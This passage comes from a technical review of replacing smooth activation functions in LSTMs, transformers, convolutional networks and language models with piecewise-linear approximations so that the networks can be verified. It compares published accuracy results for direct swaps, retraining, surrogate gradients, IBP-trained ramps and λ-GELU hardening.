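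Cₜ = fₜ · Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

where the forget gate f is a sigmoid that sets how much of the old memory survives, and i · g is new content. Suppose the input to the forget gate stays at 3. The sigmoid gives 0.953, so after 20 steps the network retains 0.953²⁰, or 38%, of what it first stored. The common hard sigmoid, a straight line with a flat piece at each end, has already reached 1 at that input, and a network that uses it retains everything. With 22 equal segments between −8 and 8, the gate would be off by at most 0.003 at this point, and the network would retain about 36%.

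So swapping in hard tanh and hard sigmoid could damage an LSTM that tolerates a 22-segment approximation well. Qian, Ling and Schiele (2026) use these hard functions in *Energy Efficient LSTM Accelerators for Embedded FPGAs through Parameterised Architecture Design*, but they rely on training the network with them. An earlier design of theirs kept the smooth functions and needed a 256-entry lookup table for acceptable precision.

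An LSTM is not a piecewise-linear network even if all its activations are piecewise linear. Its update multiplies the gate by the memory, and the product is not linear because both vary.

### Sixteen segments in a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image classifiers, often use GELU in their feedforward layers. *DAPA* (Xiang and Wang, 2026) contains the clearest recent measurements of a swap in these networks. Xiang and Wang replaced GELU in pretrained models with 16 straight segments, left the weights unchanged, and tested the models in 32-bit floating point.

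They fitted the segments in two ways. One minimises the ordinary mean squared error, which treats all inputs in the range alike. For the other, Xiang and Wang ran the network on sample data, recorded the values that reached GELU, and chose the knots so that each segment receives a sixteenth of them. They then fitted a line to each segment by minimising a weighted error,

1/(b − a) · ∫ p(x) · (f(x) − g(x))² dx

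where a and b are the ends of the segment, p(x) is how often the input x occurs, f is GELU and g is the line.

Suppose two approximations of an activation function are each off by 0.1 over a different interval of length 0.5 and exact everywhere else. Their unweighted mean squared errors are equal. If 30% of the inputs fall in the first interval and 0.3% in the second, the first approximation's mean squared error, weighted by input frequency, is 100 times the second's.

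The image models classify ImageNet images. For the language model GPT-2, the measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the actual next words.

| Model | Exact GELU | Ordinary fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 75.51% | 73.82% | 75.51% |
| ViT-Small | 81.40% | 80.81% | 81.41% |
| ViT-Base | 81.66% | 81.35% | 81.69% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 74.53% | 73.92% | 74.55% |
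| DeiT-Small | 81.17% | 80.85% | 81.11% |
| DeiT-Base | 83.32% | 83.13% | 82.90% |
| Swin-Small | 83.20% | 82.96% | 83.24% |
| Swin-Base | 85.12% | 84.81% | 85.08% |
| GPT-2 (perplexity) | 29.37 | 36.50 | 29.47 |

The eight image models each lost between 0.19 and 1.69 percentage points of accuracy with the ordinary fit. With the weighted fit, seven of them stayed within 0.06 points of their original accuracy, which is 30 images out of 50,000. The method needs little data, since ViT-Small's accuracy stayed between 81.46% and 81.51% as the number of sample images changed.

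These results are excellent for chip design, but they do not make the models easy to verify exactly. ViT-Tiny evaluates GELU about 1.8 million times for a single image, and each evaluation now has 16 cases. Attention, the step that exchanges information between tokens, also multiplies computed values together, so the swapped model is still not piecewise-linear. Xiang and Wang fit each line separately, so neighbouring lines may not meet, and a verifier would have to represent the small jumps between them.

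*Uni-SFU* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates six activation functions and tests over 700 image networks, whose top-1 accuracy stayed within 1.02% of the original. The networks were presumably not retrained, since retraining that many would be an enormous job. However, the pieces can be curves of up to third degree. In the paper's example, only six of the 11 pieces that approximate the smooth activation SiLU are straight. The mean squared error was below 8.22 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a typical difference of 0.0003. Straight segments would need knots roughly 0.1 apart to come that close to tanh. If the 1.02% is a measured drop, at least one network lost about a point of accuracy to an error that small.

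Tests with smooth approximations of GELU show a similar spread. A popular one, x · σ(1.702x), where σ is the sigmoid, stays within about 0.02 of GELU. In *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026), it lowered the accuracy of a DeiT-Tiny model on pet photographs from 91.33% to 90.27% in 32-bit arithmetic. GPT-2 was affected less in *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (2026), where using a closed-form approximation of GELU in all 12 layers raised perplexity from 29.249 to 29.314. In *TR-PTQ* (2026), Levy, Teman and Pugachov warn that the sigmoid form is reliable only in models trained with it. The GPT-2 result suggests that this is too strict as a general rule.

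### Keeping rounding apart

Chip designers usually reduce numerical precision and replace activations at the same time, so published accuracy losses often combine the two effects. Xiang and Wang tested them separately. After replacing both GELU and the exponential inside softmax, they switched the approximated functions from 32-bit floating point to 16-bit fixed point. Accuracy fell by another 0.25 points for ViT-Tiny and by 0.10 points or less for every other image model.

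The effects of replacing the activation and reducing numerical precision do not simply add up. In one compiled version of the DeiT-Tiny pet classifier, switching from 32-bit to a 16-bit floating-point format lowered accuracy by 0.27 points with exact GELU but raised it by 0.46 with the sigmoid form. Testing only in 16 bits would therefore show a loss of 0.33 points from the replacement, compared with 1.06 in 32 bits. Levy and colleagues found the opposite interaction, in which rounding amplified the error of an approximate GELU.

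*Exploring Runtime-Configurable Piecewise Linear Function Interpolation for FPGA-Based LLM Hardware Acceleration* (2026) measured the error of piecewise-linear approximations of functions including GELU and tanh in several fixed-point formats. Rounding caused most of the error at low precision, while the approximation itself caused most of it at high precision. The paper's measurements don't cover the accuracy of any network. Swapping the activation for verification usually leaves the number format unchanged, so the 32-bit results are the relevant ones.

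### Why some networks lose more than others

Depth does not predict which networks lose the most accuracy, although Yang's team blamed accumulating error for AlexNet's collapse. AlexNet has half as many layers as VGG-16 and lost far more accuracy, though on a harder dataset. The three ViT models all have 12 blocks, yet with the ordinary fit they lost 1.69, 0.59 and 0.31 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The Swin models have 24 blocks and lost only 0.24 and 0.31 points. Transformers add each block's output to a signal that bypasses the block, so errors can move forward without being amplified by later layers. AlexNet and VGG-16 lack this bypass, so depth may well matter more for them.

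Width may also explain the ViT results, because a neuron in a wider layer adds up more errors, and more of them can cancel. But ViT-Tiny lost 1.69 points and DeiT-Tiny lost 0.61, even though they have almost the same architecture and similar accuracy. They differ mainly in how they were trained, so much of the gap must come from the weights.

Narrow gaps between class scores may explain the larger accuracy losses, and Yang's results are consistent with this. Accuracy barely fell on MNIST, which has ten easily separated classes, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 classes and AlexNet classified only 42% of the images correctly before the swap. The least accurate transformers also tended to lose the most. However, none of these studies reports the score gaps, which would be easy to record. GPT-2's perplexity could rise even if the gaps were wide, because it depends on the predicted probabilities, which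 can change even when the most likely word stays the same. Its rise from 29.37 to 36.50 is therefore not directly comparable with a drop in classification accuracy.

The best evidence concerns the distribution of inputs to the neurons, because Xiang and Wang varied the fit while keeping the weights and the number of segments fixed. They also compared approximations of differing quality. In the three ViT models, from largest to smallest, the correlation between error weighted by the input distribution and change in accuracy was 0.65, 0.94 and 0.97. For ordinary mean squared error it was 0.19, 0.32 and 0.49, with none of these values clearly different from zero. In GPT-2, the correlation was 0.90 for weighted error and 0.23 for mean squared error. The confidence intervals imply only 12 to 15 approximations per model, so the exact values are uncertain, but weighted error had the higher correlation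 in all four models.

DeiT-Base is the exception, losing 0.42 points with the weighted fit and 0.19 with the ordinary one. Xiang and Wang pool the inputs from all layers into one distribution, which may produce a poor fit for a layer with unusual inputs. The weighted error also doesn't account for how much later layers amplify an error, which Schwartz and colleagues use to divide segments among neurons.

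When the segments are fitted to typical inputs, the approximation is coarsest where inputs are rare. Errors there barely affect test accuracy, but verification also covers inputs unlike any in the test set, and those can drive neurons into the ranges where the segments fit worst. A piecewise-linear network can therefore lose almost no test accuracy in the swap and still differ substantially from the smooth network at the input that determines whether a property holds.

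## Retraining after the swap, or training with straight segments from the start

Retraining the weights can often recover accuracy lost when a network's smooth activations are swapped for piecewise-linear ones. Ehlers proposed replacing exponential linear units with ReLU nodes, fine-tuning the network and verifying only the final version, but did not test the idea and noted that practitioners rarely changed a network's architecture partway through learning. Chip designers and language-model researchers have since tried similar methods for other purposes, without running a verifier.

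The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network with the smooth activation.
2. Replace the activation with a piecewise-linear one and keep the weights.
3. Continue training with the straight segments in place, usually for a small fraction of the original training time.
4. Fix the weights, measure the accuracy again and verify the result.

In the third step, the training program needs the slope of every activation. For a piecewise-linear function, this is simply the slope of the segment on which the input falls. One five-segment approximation of tanh has these slopes:

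- 1 for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5
- 0.417 for inputs between 0.5 and 1.7 in size
- 0 for larger inputs

The program therefore uses a slope of 0.417 at z = 1.2, where the slope of tanh is 0.305, and a slope of 0 at z = 2, where the slope of tanh is still 0.07. The piecewise-linear function has no defined slope at its corners, so software uses the slope of a neighbouring segment. This choice rarely matters because few inputs land exactly on a corner.

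Neurons can still get stuck on flat segments during retraining. This should do less harm than in training from random weights, because a stuck neuron keeps weights that the smooth training had already made useful.

### Three segments in an optical receiver

The most detailed test of retraining comes from telecommunications. Light pulses distort as they travel through a long fibre, and at the receiver a program called an equaliser tries to undo the distortion. In *Implementing Neural Network-Based Equalizers in a Coherent Optical Transmission System*, Freire, Srivallapanondh and colleagues (2022) built neural-network equalisers for a link of 17 spans of 70 km each. One was a recurrent network with 35 LSTM units in each direction, followed by a convolutional layer. It took 81 received symbols at a time and recovered 61 of them.

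They measured performance by the Q-factor, which restates the share of wrongly received bits, the bit error rate (BER), in decibels:

Q = 20 · log₁₀(√2 · erfc⁻¹(2 · BER))

Here erfc⁻¹ is the inverse of the complementary error function, which describes the tails of the bell curve. If the noise follows a bell curve, the quantity inside the logarithm is the distance between the signal and the decision threshold, in standard deviations. A higher Q-factor means fewer wrong bits. At 0 dB about 16% of the bits are wrong, and at 5.5 dB about 3% are. On simulated data, the recurrent equaliser reached 5.24 dB, or 3.4% wrong bits, which was 1.3 dB better than standard processing.

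Freire and colleagues then replaced tanh and sigmoid together, using approximations with 3, 5, 7 or 9 segments. Their three-segment tanh is close to hard tanh:

- −1 for z ≤ −1.1
- 0.909z for z between −1.1 and 1.1
- 1 for z > 1.1

The three-segment tanh has an approximation error of 0.20, compared with 0.238 for hard tanh. The three-segment sigmoid is the same function rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with corners at −2.2 and 2.2.

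Without retraining, the Q-factor rose clearly as the number of segments increased. After retraining, the number of segments hardly mattered, and even with three the equaliser performed almost as well as with the original functions. The paper plots these Q-factors without tabulating them, so the exact difference is not available. This is the best evidence that an approximation as crude as hard tanh can work in a network that began with tanh, if the weights can adapt.

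The segments that fit the activation curve most closely may not be the best ones for the network. When Freire and colleagues minimised the area between the approximation and the curve, the Q-factor dropped noticeably. They got better results from a grid search that tried different coefficients in the trained network and kept those with the highest Q-factor. Xiang and Wang's results with the weighted fit for GELU also suggest this.

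Retraining the existing weights worked better than training from scratch with random ones. For piecewise-linear functions, the advantage was mainly speed, because training from scratch took considerably longer to converge. For look-up tables and polynomial approximations, training from scratch also gave a worse final result.

Third, the team kept the weights fixed and trained only the coefficients of the segments, but performance was unacceptable with few segments. This is unsurprising because a symmetric three-segment tanh without jumps has only one adjustable number, the position of its corner, while the network has thousands of weights that can each compensate for a different error.

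Retraining also has limits. The recurrent network could not learn to compensate when it had fewer than three segments. Look-up tables were harder to retrain than sloping segments. Without retraining, a table needed 9 bits to match the original functions. Retraining considerably improved tables with 3 to 7 bits, but the result was never acceptable below 4 bits. Freire and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the table's jumps, because a small change in a weight often leaves the output unchanged and training gets stuck. This may partly explain why AlexNet still lost over 7 points after Yang's team retrained it with a staircase version of tanh.

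The study used one small network and one task, and an LSTM is not piecewise-linear even with these activations. The printed nine-segment formulas also contain misprints, so they need checking before being reused in a verifier. For example, one slope of the tanh approximation appears as 0.269382, but the pieces meet only if it is 0.69382.

### One more epoch for image networks

For feedforward image networks, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, measured what happens when networks trained with GELU switch to ReLU and train for one more epoch, meaning one pass through the training data. They were interested in ReLU because it outputs exact zeros, which a computer can skip. They converted three networks:

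- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every neuron connects to every neuron of the next layer, on CIFAR-10
- ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, also on CIFAR-10
- MaxViT-Tiny, which combines convolutions with attention, on ImageNet

The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the same architecture trained with ReLU from the start.

| Network | GELU | ReLU after one epoch | Change, in points | ReLU from the start |
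|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 51.49% | 51.55% | +0.06 | 46.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.03% | 93.05% | −0.98 | 93.8% |
| MaxViT-Tiny | 70.30% | 70.15% | −0.15 | 69.6% |

They also converted ResNet-18 to NoisyReLU, which adds random noise to negative inputs during training and becomes an ordinary ReLU afterwards. That version reached 92.31% accuracy, a loss of 1.72 points, which was the largest in the study.

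Shvetsov and colleagues recommend brief fine-tuning after the swap over training with ReLU from the start. Their results support this for the MLP and MaxViT-Tiny, but the ResNet-18 trained with ReLU throughout was 0.75 points more accurate than the converted one. ResNet-18 was also the only one of the three networks in which normalisation layers centre the values before each activation. Perhaps ReLU causes fewer training problems there, which would leave less to gain from training with a smooth activation first.

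The paper reports the accuracy lost after the extra epoch but not before it, so the amount that retraining recovered is unknown. It also has no comparison in which the GELU network trains for an extra epoch. This matters most for the MLP, which trained for only five epochs in the paper's standard set-up. A gain of 0.06 points is six images out of 10,000 and could easily come from the additional training.

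Shvetsov and colleagues explain the small losses by arguing that training tends to push weights, and therefore the inputs to activations, below zero. GELU's outputs for most negative inputs are already close to zero, so setting those outputs to exactly zero changes little. In the converted networks, between 58% and 74% of activation outputs were zero. They also conclude that fine-tuning barely changes the weights, based on the share of negative inputs, which rose from 63% to 70% in the MLP. This evidence is indirect, because many different sets of weights could produce the same share.

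The converted MLP and ResNet-18 are piecewise-linear, so an exact verifier could in principle accept them, although ResNet-18 has far more neurons than the networks such tools usually verify. MaxViT-Tiny is not piecewise-linear because it still contains attention.

### Switching late in a language model's training

Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, ran a similar test at a much larger scale. They trained language models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters using SiLU, a smooth activation defined as z · σ(z), and switched to ReLU for the last 5% of the training steps. The loss jumped at the switch but recovered quickly. By then the learning rate was about 60 times smaller than at its peak, much as it would be in fine-tuning.

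Switching to ReLU alone did not produce a good model, so the team prepared the network for the switch. During the first 95% of training, each negative input went through SiLU or ReLU at random. In the version below, each negative input had a 30% chance of going through SiLU, and all positive inputs went through SiLU. The table gives the loss on new text, where lower is better.

| Training | Activation in use | Loss, 1.5 billion | Loss, 3 billion |
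|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU throughout | SiLU | 2.122 | 1.974 |
| ReLU throughout | ReLU | 2.161 | 2.043 |
| random mixture, no final ReLU phase | ReLU | 2.305 | 2.257 |
| random mixture, then ReLU for the last 5% | ReLU | 2.138 | 1.992 |

Without the final phase, replacing the mixture with ReLU raised the loss well above that of a model trained with ReLU from the start. With the final phase, the loss came within 0.016 of the SiLU model's for the smaller model and 0.018 for the larger one, which is about 2% higher perplexity in both cases. Training with ReLU throughout raised perplexity over SiLU by 4% and 7%, respectively. The short final phase therefore removed more than half of ReLU's disadvantage in the smaller model and about three-quarters in the larger one.

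Lomeli and colleagues wanted faster text generation, and their models are not candidates for exact verification because they contain attention as well as gated layers, which multiply the activation's output by another computed value. But their random mixture could also prepare a feedforward network for a later swap. *λ-GELU* (2026) prepares networks by hardening, which makes the change gradually.

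### Straight segments with smooth slopes

A training program can also use ReLU to compute outputs and a smooth function's slope to adjust the weights. The network is then piecewise-linear from the beginning, but a neuron with a negative input can still learn. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) introduces a method of this kind called SUGAR. If s(z) is the smooth slope, the program computes

m = z · [s(z)]

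output = m − [m] + [ReLU(z)]

The square brackets mark values that the program treats as constants when it calculates slopes. The two copies of m cancel in the output, which leaves ReLU(z). Only the m without brackets contributes to the slope, which is therefore s(z).

One choice for s is the slope of the B-SiLU function, (z + 1.67) · σ(z) − 0.835. At z = −0.5 the ReLU outputs 0, but the program uses a slope of 0.65 instead of 0. The weight updates therefore no longer follow the true gradient of the network, so a step that should reduce the error may increase it.

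In the paper's first tests, the piecewise-linear networks were much more accurate than the smooth ones. The smooth networks used B-SiLU for both outputs and slopes, while the piecewise-linear networks used ReLU for the outputs and B-SiLU only for the slopes. With ReLU outputs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 76.76% to 86.42% for ResNet-18 and from 78.50% to 88.35% for VGG-16. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 48.99% to 56.51% for ResNet-18 and from 48.73% to 64.47% for VGG-16.

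However, the experiments deliberately left out data augmentation, the standard practice of training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images. Shvetsov and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 93.8% on CIFAR-10 with plain ReLU and 92.1% with SUGAR. SUGAR also lowered MaxViT-Tiny's accuracy from 69.6% to 51.5% and the MLP's from 46.6% to 40.8%. But it raised the MLP's accuracy from 44.7% to 48.6% when the MLP had a normalisation layer that rescales values without centring them. Shvetsov and colleagues attribute the failures to noisy gradients.

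*The Resurrection of the ReLU* also reports that B-SiLU reduced a Swin Transformer's accuracy from 61.25% with plain ReLU to 57.15%. A milder slope function, NeLU, gave 61.48%, compared with 61.39% for GELU, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Results were equally close on the convolutional network Conv2NeXt, at 83.95% with the best NeLU setting, 83.74% with GELU and 83.85% with plain ReLU. With a well-chosen slope, the method can match GELU on these tasks, but plain ReLU can too.

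The smooth slope is used only during training. The trained network is an ordinary ReLU network, so a verifier needs no special support for it.

### Piecewise-linear from start to finish

Training with straight segments throughout avoids the swap but may produce a less accurate network. The size of the drop in accuracy depends heavily on the task. In Shvetsov and colleagues' image networks, the difference between GELU and ReLU ranged from 0.3 points for ResNet-18 to 4.5 for the MLP.

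Results for small language models are just as mixed. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), ReLU models had a perplexity about 10% worse than models with the smooth functions GELU, sigmoid or softplus. They also correctly predicted the last word of 21% to 22% of passages in the LAMBADA test, compared with 25% to 27% for the GELU models that trained successfully. But in *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026), a ReLU model that predicted Shakespeare's text letter by letter had a perplexity of 4.63, slightly better than GELU's 4.70. GELU did better by 1% to 2% in two other language experiments. A developer who could use either activation would do well to train both versions before assuming a smooth one is necessary.

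All these comparisons involve ordinary training. Developers who care about verification may prefer to make provability part of the training goal, and this changes which activation works best. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, designed a piecewise-linear activation for that purpose, the parameterized ramp. In its simplest form it has three segments:

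- 0 for z ≤ 0
- z for z between 0 and r
- r for z ≥ r

Each neuron has its own r, which training adjusts along with the weights. With r = 2, the function is hard tanh moved one unit to the right and one unit up.

The training method, interval bound propagation (IBP), starts from the range within which each pixel may vary and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it combines the lower ends of inputs that have positive weights with the upper ends of inputs that have negative ones. The ranges for the last layer give the worst margin between the correct class and its rivals that the bounds allow. Training then minimises

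κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (loss at the worst margin)

where κ sets the balance between accuracy and provable robustness.

Under this method, most ReLU neurons become dead: they output 0 for every allowed change to the image. In a normally trained network, Lyu and colleagues found that over 95% of ReLU neurons could be on either side of the corner. A dead neuron blocks disturbances, which helps robustness, but it carries no information and receives no gradient. With the ramp, a neuron can also be stable on the upper flat segment, where it outputs r instead of 0. A considerable number of neurons in the trained ramp networks were stable in this way.

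The table compares ReLU with a ramp whose lower part starts with a slope of 0.01, which shrinks to zero during training. The verified error is the percentage of images for which IBP cannot guarantee the correct class under every allowed change. CROWN-IBP varies the training method by using tighter bounds early on. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Data, largest pixel change | Training | ReLU, ordinary / verified error | Ramp, ordinary / verified error |
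|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 39.22% / 55.19% | 34.17% / 47.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.48% / 46.03% | 28.18% / 45.74% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 58.43% / 70.81% | 55.28% / 67.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 54.02% / 66.94% | 51.94% / 65.19% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | IBP | 2.74% / 14.80% | 2.16% / 10.90% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | CROWN-IBP | 2.17% / 12.06% | 2.36% / 10.68% |

The ramp had a lower verified error in all six settings and a lower ordinary error in five. Its shrinking slope accounts for part of the improvement. With IBP at 8/255, a ReLU with the same slope achieved more than half of it, reaching a verified error of 68.32%. With CROWN-IBP at 8/255, though, that ReLU did worse than a plain one, at 72.28%, while the ramp still did better than the plain one. The adjustable corners made each epoch on MNIST 1.09 times as long with IBP and 1.51 times as long with CROWN-IBP.

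Unlike the other experiments in this section, this one involved verification. IBP is sound but not complete, so the verified error may include images on which the network is robust. On CIFAR-10, even the best network in the table misclassified 28% of unaltered images, compared with about 6% for Shvetsov and colleagues' ResNet-18. That gap is far larger than most of the differences between activations, and most of it probably comes from training for provable robustness, though the networks also differ.

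Lyu and colleagues compared the ramp only with ReLU and its sloped variant. They could also have trained a smooth network with IBP, which works for any activation that never decreases, including tanh. Their results show that the choice of segments matters, but without a smooth network for comparison, they don't show whether straight segments reduce accuracy.

### Why a retrained network needs a new proof

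An exact verifier treats the weights as fixed numbers. If retraining changes any of them, the earlier proof concerns a different function, and even a small change can make the property false. The toy network from the first section,

y = f(2x) + f(x − 1)

with f the hard tanh, never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 1. Suppose that retraining raises the weight on the first neuron's output from 1 to 1.05. At x = 1, the network now outputs 1.05 · 1 + 0, which violates the property. Its accuracy on a test set might not change at all.

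Proving the property once for all weights near the current ones would allow free fine-tuning within those limits, but it makes the weight an unknown too, so the term w · f(2x) multiplies two unknowns together. Fixing the segment of every neuron then no longer produces a linear problem. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that mixed-integer linear programs of reasonable size cannot express the question in general unless the complexity classes NP and ∃ℝ are equal. ∃ℝ covers questions about whether systems of polynomial equations and inequalities have real solutions, and most researchers expect it to be larger than NP.

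After retraining, a proof about the piecewise-linear network also cannot be extended to the original smooth network by adding the approximation error. The layer-by-layer error bound assumes that the two networks have the same weights and differ only in their activations. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the bound no longer limits the distance between the two outputs, however many segments the new activation has.

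## Sharpening the activation gradually during training

Hardening steadily sharpens a smooth activation during training, so the weights adapt before the activation is replaced rather than after. By the end, the activation is so close to piecewise-linear that replacing it should hardly change the network. The replacement leaves the weights fixed, so the layer-by-layer error bound still applies, unlike after fine-tuning. None of the studies in this section ran a verifier.

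### From GELU to ReLU with one parameter

Only one study appears to have hardened a smooth activation in order to swap it for a piecewise-linear one: *λ-GELU*, which Cristian Pérez-Corral and colleagues published in March 2026. They add a parameter λ to the formula for GELU:

f(x) = x · Φ(λx)

The factor Φ(λx) acts as a gate that multiplies the input by a value between 0 and 1. When λ = 1, the function is GELU. As λ grows, the gate opens more abruptly around zero. In the limit, it is closed for negative inputs and fully open for positive ones, which gives ReLU.

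To choose a final value for λ, the team calculated the area between the gate and the step function H, which jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Both sides of zero contribute equally, and substituting u = λx gives

∫ |H(x) − Φ(λx)| dx = (2/λ) · ∫₀^∞ (1 − Φ(u)) du = 2/(λ√(2π)) ≈ 0.798/λ

The team allowed an area of 0.005, which requires a λ of about 160.

The error bounds for a whole network depend on a different quantity, the largest difference between the two activations. For the gate alone this never shrinks, because right beside zero the gate is always about ½ away from the step. The activation multiplies the gate by x, which is tiny there, so its error does shrink. Both functions can be written in terms of λx:

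x · Φ(λx) = GELU(λx)/λ

ReLU(x) = ReLU(λx)/λ

GELU and ReLU differ by at most 0.170, so λ-GELU differs from ReLU by at most 0.170/λ, or about 0.0011 at λ = 160. In the three-layer example with weight norm 2, this lowers the bound on the output error from 1.19 to 0.0074. λ only needs to exceed 34 to keep the activation's own error below 0.005, so the target of 160 is stricter than that tolerance requires.

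However, sharpening shrinks the gradient for slightly negative inputs. At x = −0.05 the slope of GELU is 0.46, but with λ = 160 it is practically zero. Late in training, a neuron whose inputs are all slightly negative learns no more than a ReLU neuron would, so any benefit of the smooth activation has to come early.

### The training procedure

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train the weights and λ together for the first 25% of the epochs, with a separate λ for each activation layer.
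2. Stop learning λ and raise it in a straight line to 160 in every layer over the remaining epochs, while the weights continue to train.
3. Select the epoch with the best validation score, measured with λ-GELU still in place.
4. Replace λ-GELU with ReLU in that network, leave the weights alone and measure again.

In the first step, λ has to stay at or above 1, where the function is ordinary GELU. The program therefore adjusts an unrestricted number s and computes

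λ = 1 + ln(1 + e^(s/t))

with t = 0.1. It also gives s a learning rate nine times that of the weights.

The second step is necessary because learning alone does not sharpen the activation enough. When λ was learned throughout training, its average over the layers ended up between 1.0 for GPT-2 and 8.7 for one network on census data. The derivative of the activation with respect to λ is x² · φ(λx), where φ is the standard normal density. For large λ, this derivative is close to zero at almost every input, so the gradient for λ shrinks as the activation sharpens.

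λ increases linearly, but the approximation error depends on 1/λ, so most of the error disappears soon after hardening begins. Suppose a run lasts 100 epochs and λ is 2 after the first 25. The error is then 0.085. One epoch later, λ has reached 4.1 and the error has halved. After five epochs of hardening, it is 0.014, and the other 70 epochs remove the small remainder. A schedule that lowered the error evenly would raise λ slowly at first and steeply at the end, but the paper does not test one.

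### What hardening achieved

The team tested a four-layer MLP on Adult, a set of US census records labelled by income, and on Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing. They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the transformer DeiT-Tiny on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. For comparison, they swapped ReLU directly into ordinary GELU networks. The table gives validation accuracy, and its last column gives the accuracy of the same architecture trained with ReLU from the start.

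| Data | GELU | GELU, then swap | Hardened | Hardened, then swap | ReLU throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85% | 80% | 81% | 81% | 86% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86% | 83% | 86% | 85% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 92% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74% | 67% | 74% | 72% | 73% |
| TinyImageNet | 71% | 68% | 71% | 72% | 71% |

The most direct measurements available come from replacing GELU with ReLU and keeping the weights the same, which lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points. These losses are much larger than those of Xiang and Wang's transformers with 16 segments. ResNet-18 lost 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so the gaps between its class scores are probably narrower.

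After hardening, the swap lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. On Adult, however, the loss occurred during training instead, and the hardened network scored 81% before the swap, 4 points below the GELU network. *λ-GELU* presents Adult as a case where the replacement preserved the score, which is true only in comparison with the hardened network's already reduced score. The 4-point loss is also larger than it looks, because about 76% of the people in the data belong to the lower-income group, so always predicting that group would score 76%. Hard gates alone cannot be the cause, since the network trained with ReLU throughout reached 86%. Something about changing the activation during training must have hurt this network, and the paper does not investigate what.

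The last column is the most serious challenge to the method. Hardening ended below plain ReLU training on three of the five data sets, level with it on one and a point above it on TinyImageNet. Anyone who wants a ReLU network for these tasks could have trained one directly. This result was almost inevitable, because the GELU networks were at most a point better than the ReLU ones before hardening, so there was almost no advantage to preserve.

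### The case where GELU was better

GPT-2 was the exception. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it reached a perplexity of 28.46 with GELU and 30.48 with ReLU. Because GELU did better, a successful conversion would have been useful, but perplexity got much worse when the team swapped in ReLU, both with and without hardening. They did not report the resulting perplexities, but they suggest fine-tuning after the swap as a possible remedy.

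A failure this severe is surprising if λ was near 160, because the activation error would then have been only about 0.001. The third step of the algorithm may explain it. λ reaches 160 only in the final epoch, but the program selects the epoch with the best validation score. In the ordinary runs, GPT-2 performed best in the seventh epoch. If hardening made perplexity worse, the selected network would come from before or just after the start of hardening, when λ was still close to 1, and swapping its activation would be nearly the same as a direct swap. The same selection rule could account for the 2 points that ResNet-18 lost on CIFAR-100. Reporting λ for each selected network would show whether this happened, and restricting the selection to the last few epochs would avoid the problem.

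GELU's advantage over ReLU in GPT-2 may also be weak evidence about the two activations. The paper does not state whether training began from the published GPT-2 weights, but a perplexity of 28 after seven epochs on about two million words is hard to explain otherwise. Those weights were trained with GELU. If training did start from them, the ReLU model is itself a network whose activation was swapped, and further training brought its perplexity to within 7% of the GELU model's.

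### How far to trust the numbers

The results are averages over three random seeds. *λ-GELU* reports accuracy to the nearest percentage point, so a difference between two figures can be off by almost a point. The 1-point gain on TinyImageNet could therefore be close to zero, and elsewhere the paper gives the GELU network 72% instead of 71%. The 7-point loss on CIFAR-100 is too large to be explained by rounding. The paper does not give the spread between seeds for the swapped networks, but in its other runs the spread was at most half a point.

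The team also used the same validation split to choose the best epoch and report the result. The best of several dozen epochs will have scored well partly by chance, so the reported scores are probably a little too high. This affects the hardened and unhardened networks alike, so it should not change which scores higher.

The lack of fine-tuning is a more important omission. The directly swapped network had no further training, whereas the hardened network spent three-quarters of its training adapting to sharper gates. A fair comparison would include some retraining after the swap. With one extra epoch, the ResNet-18 that Shvetsov and colleagues converted lost slightly more accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the hardened network did. However, their method takes far less work and can start from an already trained network.

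The paper lists the verifiers Reluplex and Marabou among its reasons for wanting ReLU networks but leaves testing with them to future work. DeiT is the only converted network that would not be piecewise-linear, because it uses attention.

### Blending two activations

*A methodology for training homomorphic encryption friendly neural networks* (Baruch, Drucker and colleagues, 2021) did compare a gradual change of activation with an abrupt one followed by training. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with data it cannot read, but some versions support only addition and multiplication, which rules out ReLU. The study replaced ReLU with a polynomial, ax² + bx, with a and b learned separately for each layer. This is the reverse of a swap for verification, since it turns a piecewise-linear network into a smooth one.

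They mixed the two functions in proportions that shift over time:

f(x) = (1 − w) · ReLU(x) + w · (ax² + bx)

The weight w stays at 0 for the first three epochs, rises to 1 in equal steps over the next ten, and remains there. The table shows accuracy with this gradual change and with an abrupt change at the third epoch. In both cases, training continued after the change.

| Network and data | Abrupt | Gradual | ReLU network |
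|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, chest CT scans | 80.6% | 83.7% | 89.3% |
| AlexNet, chest X-rays | 81.1% | 88.1% | 91.6% |
| SqueezeNet, chest CT scans | 75.4% | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 75.1% | 86.9% | 90.1% |

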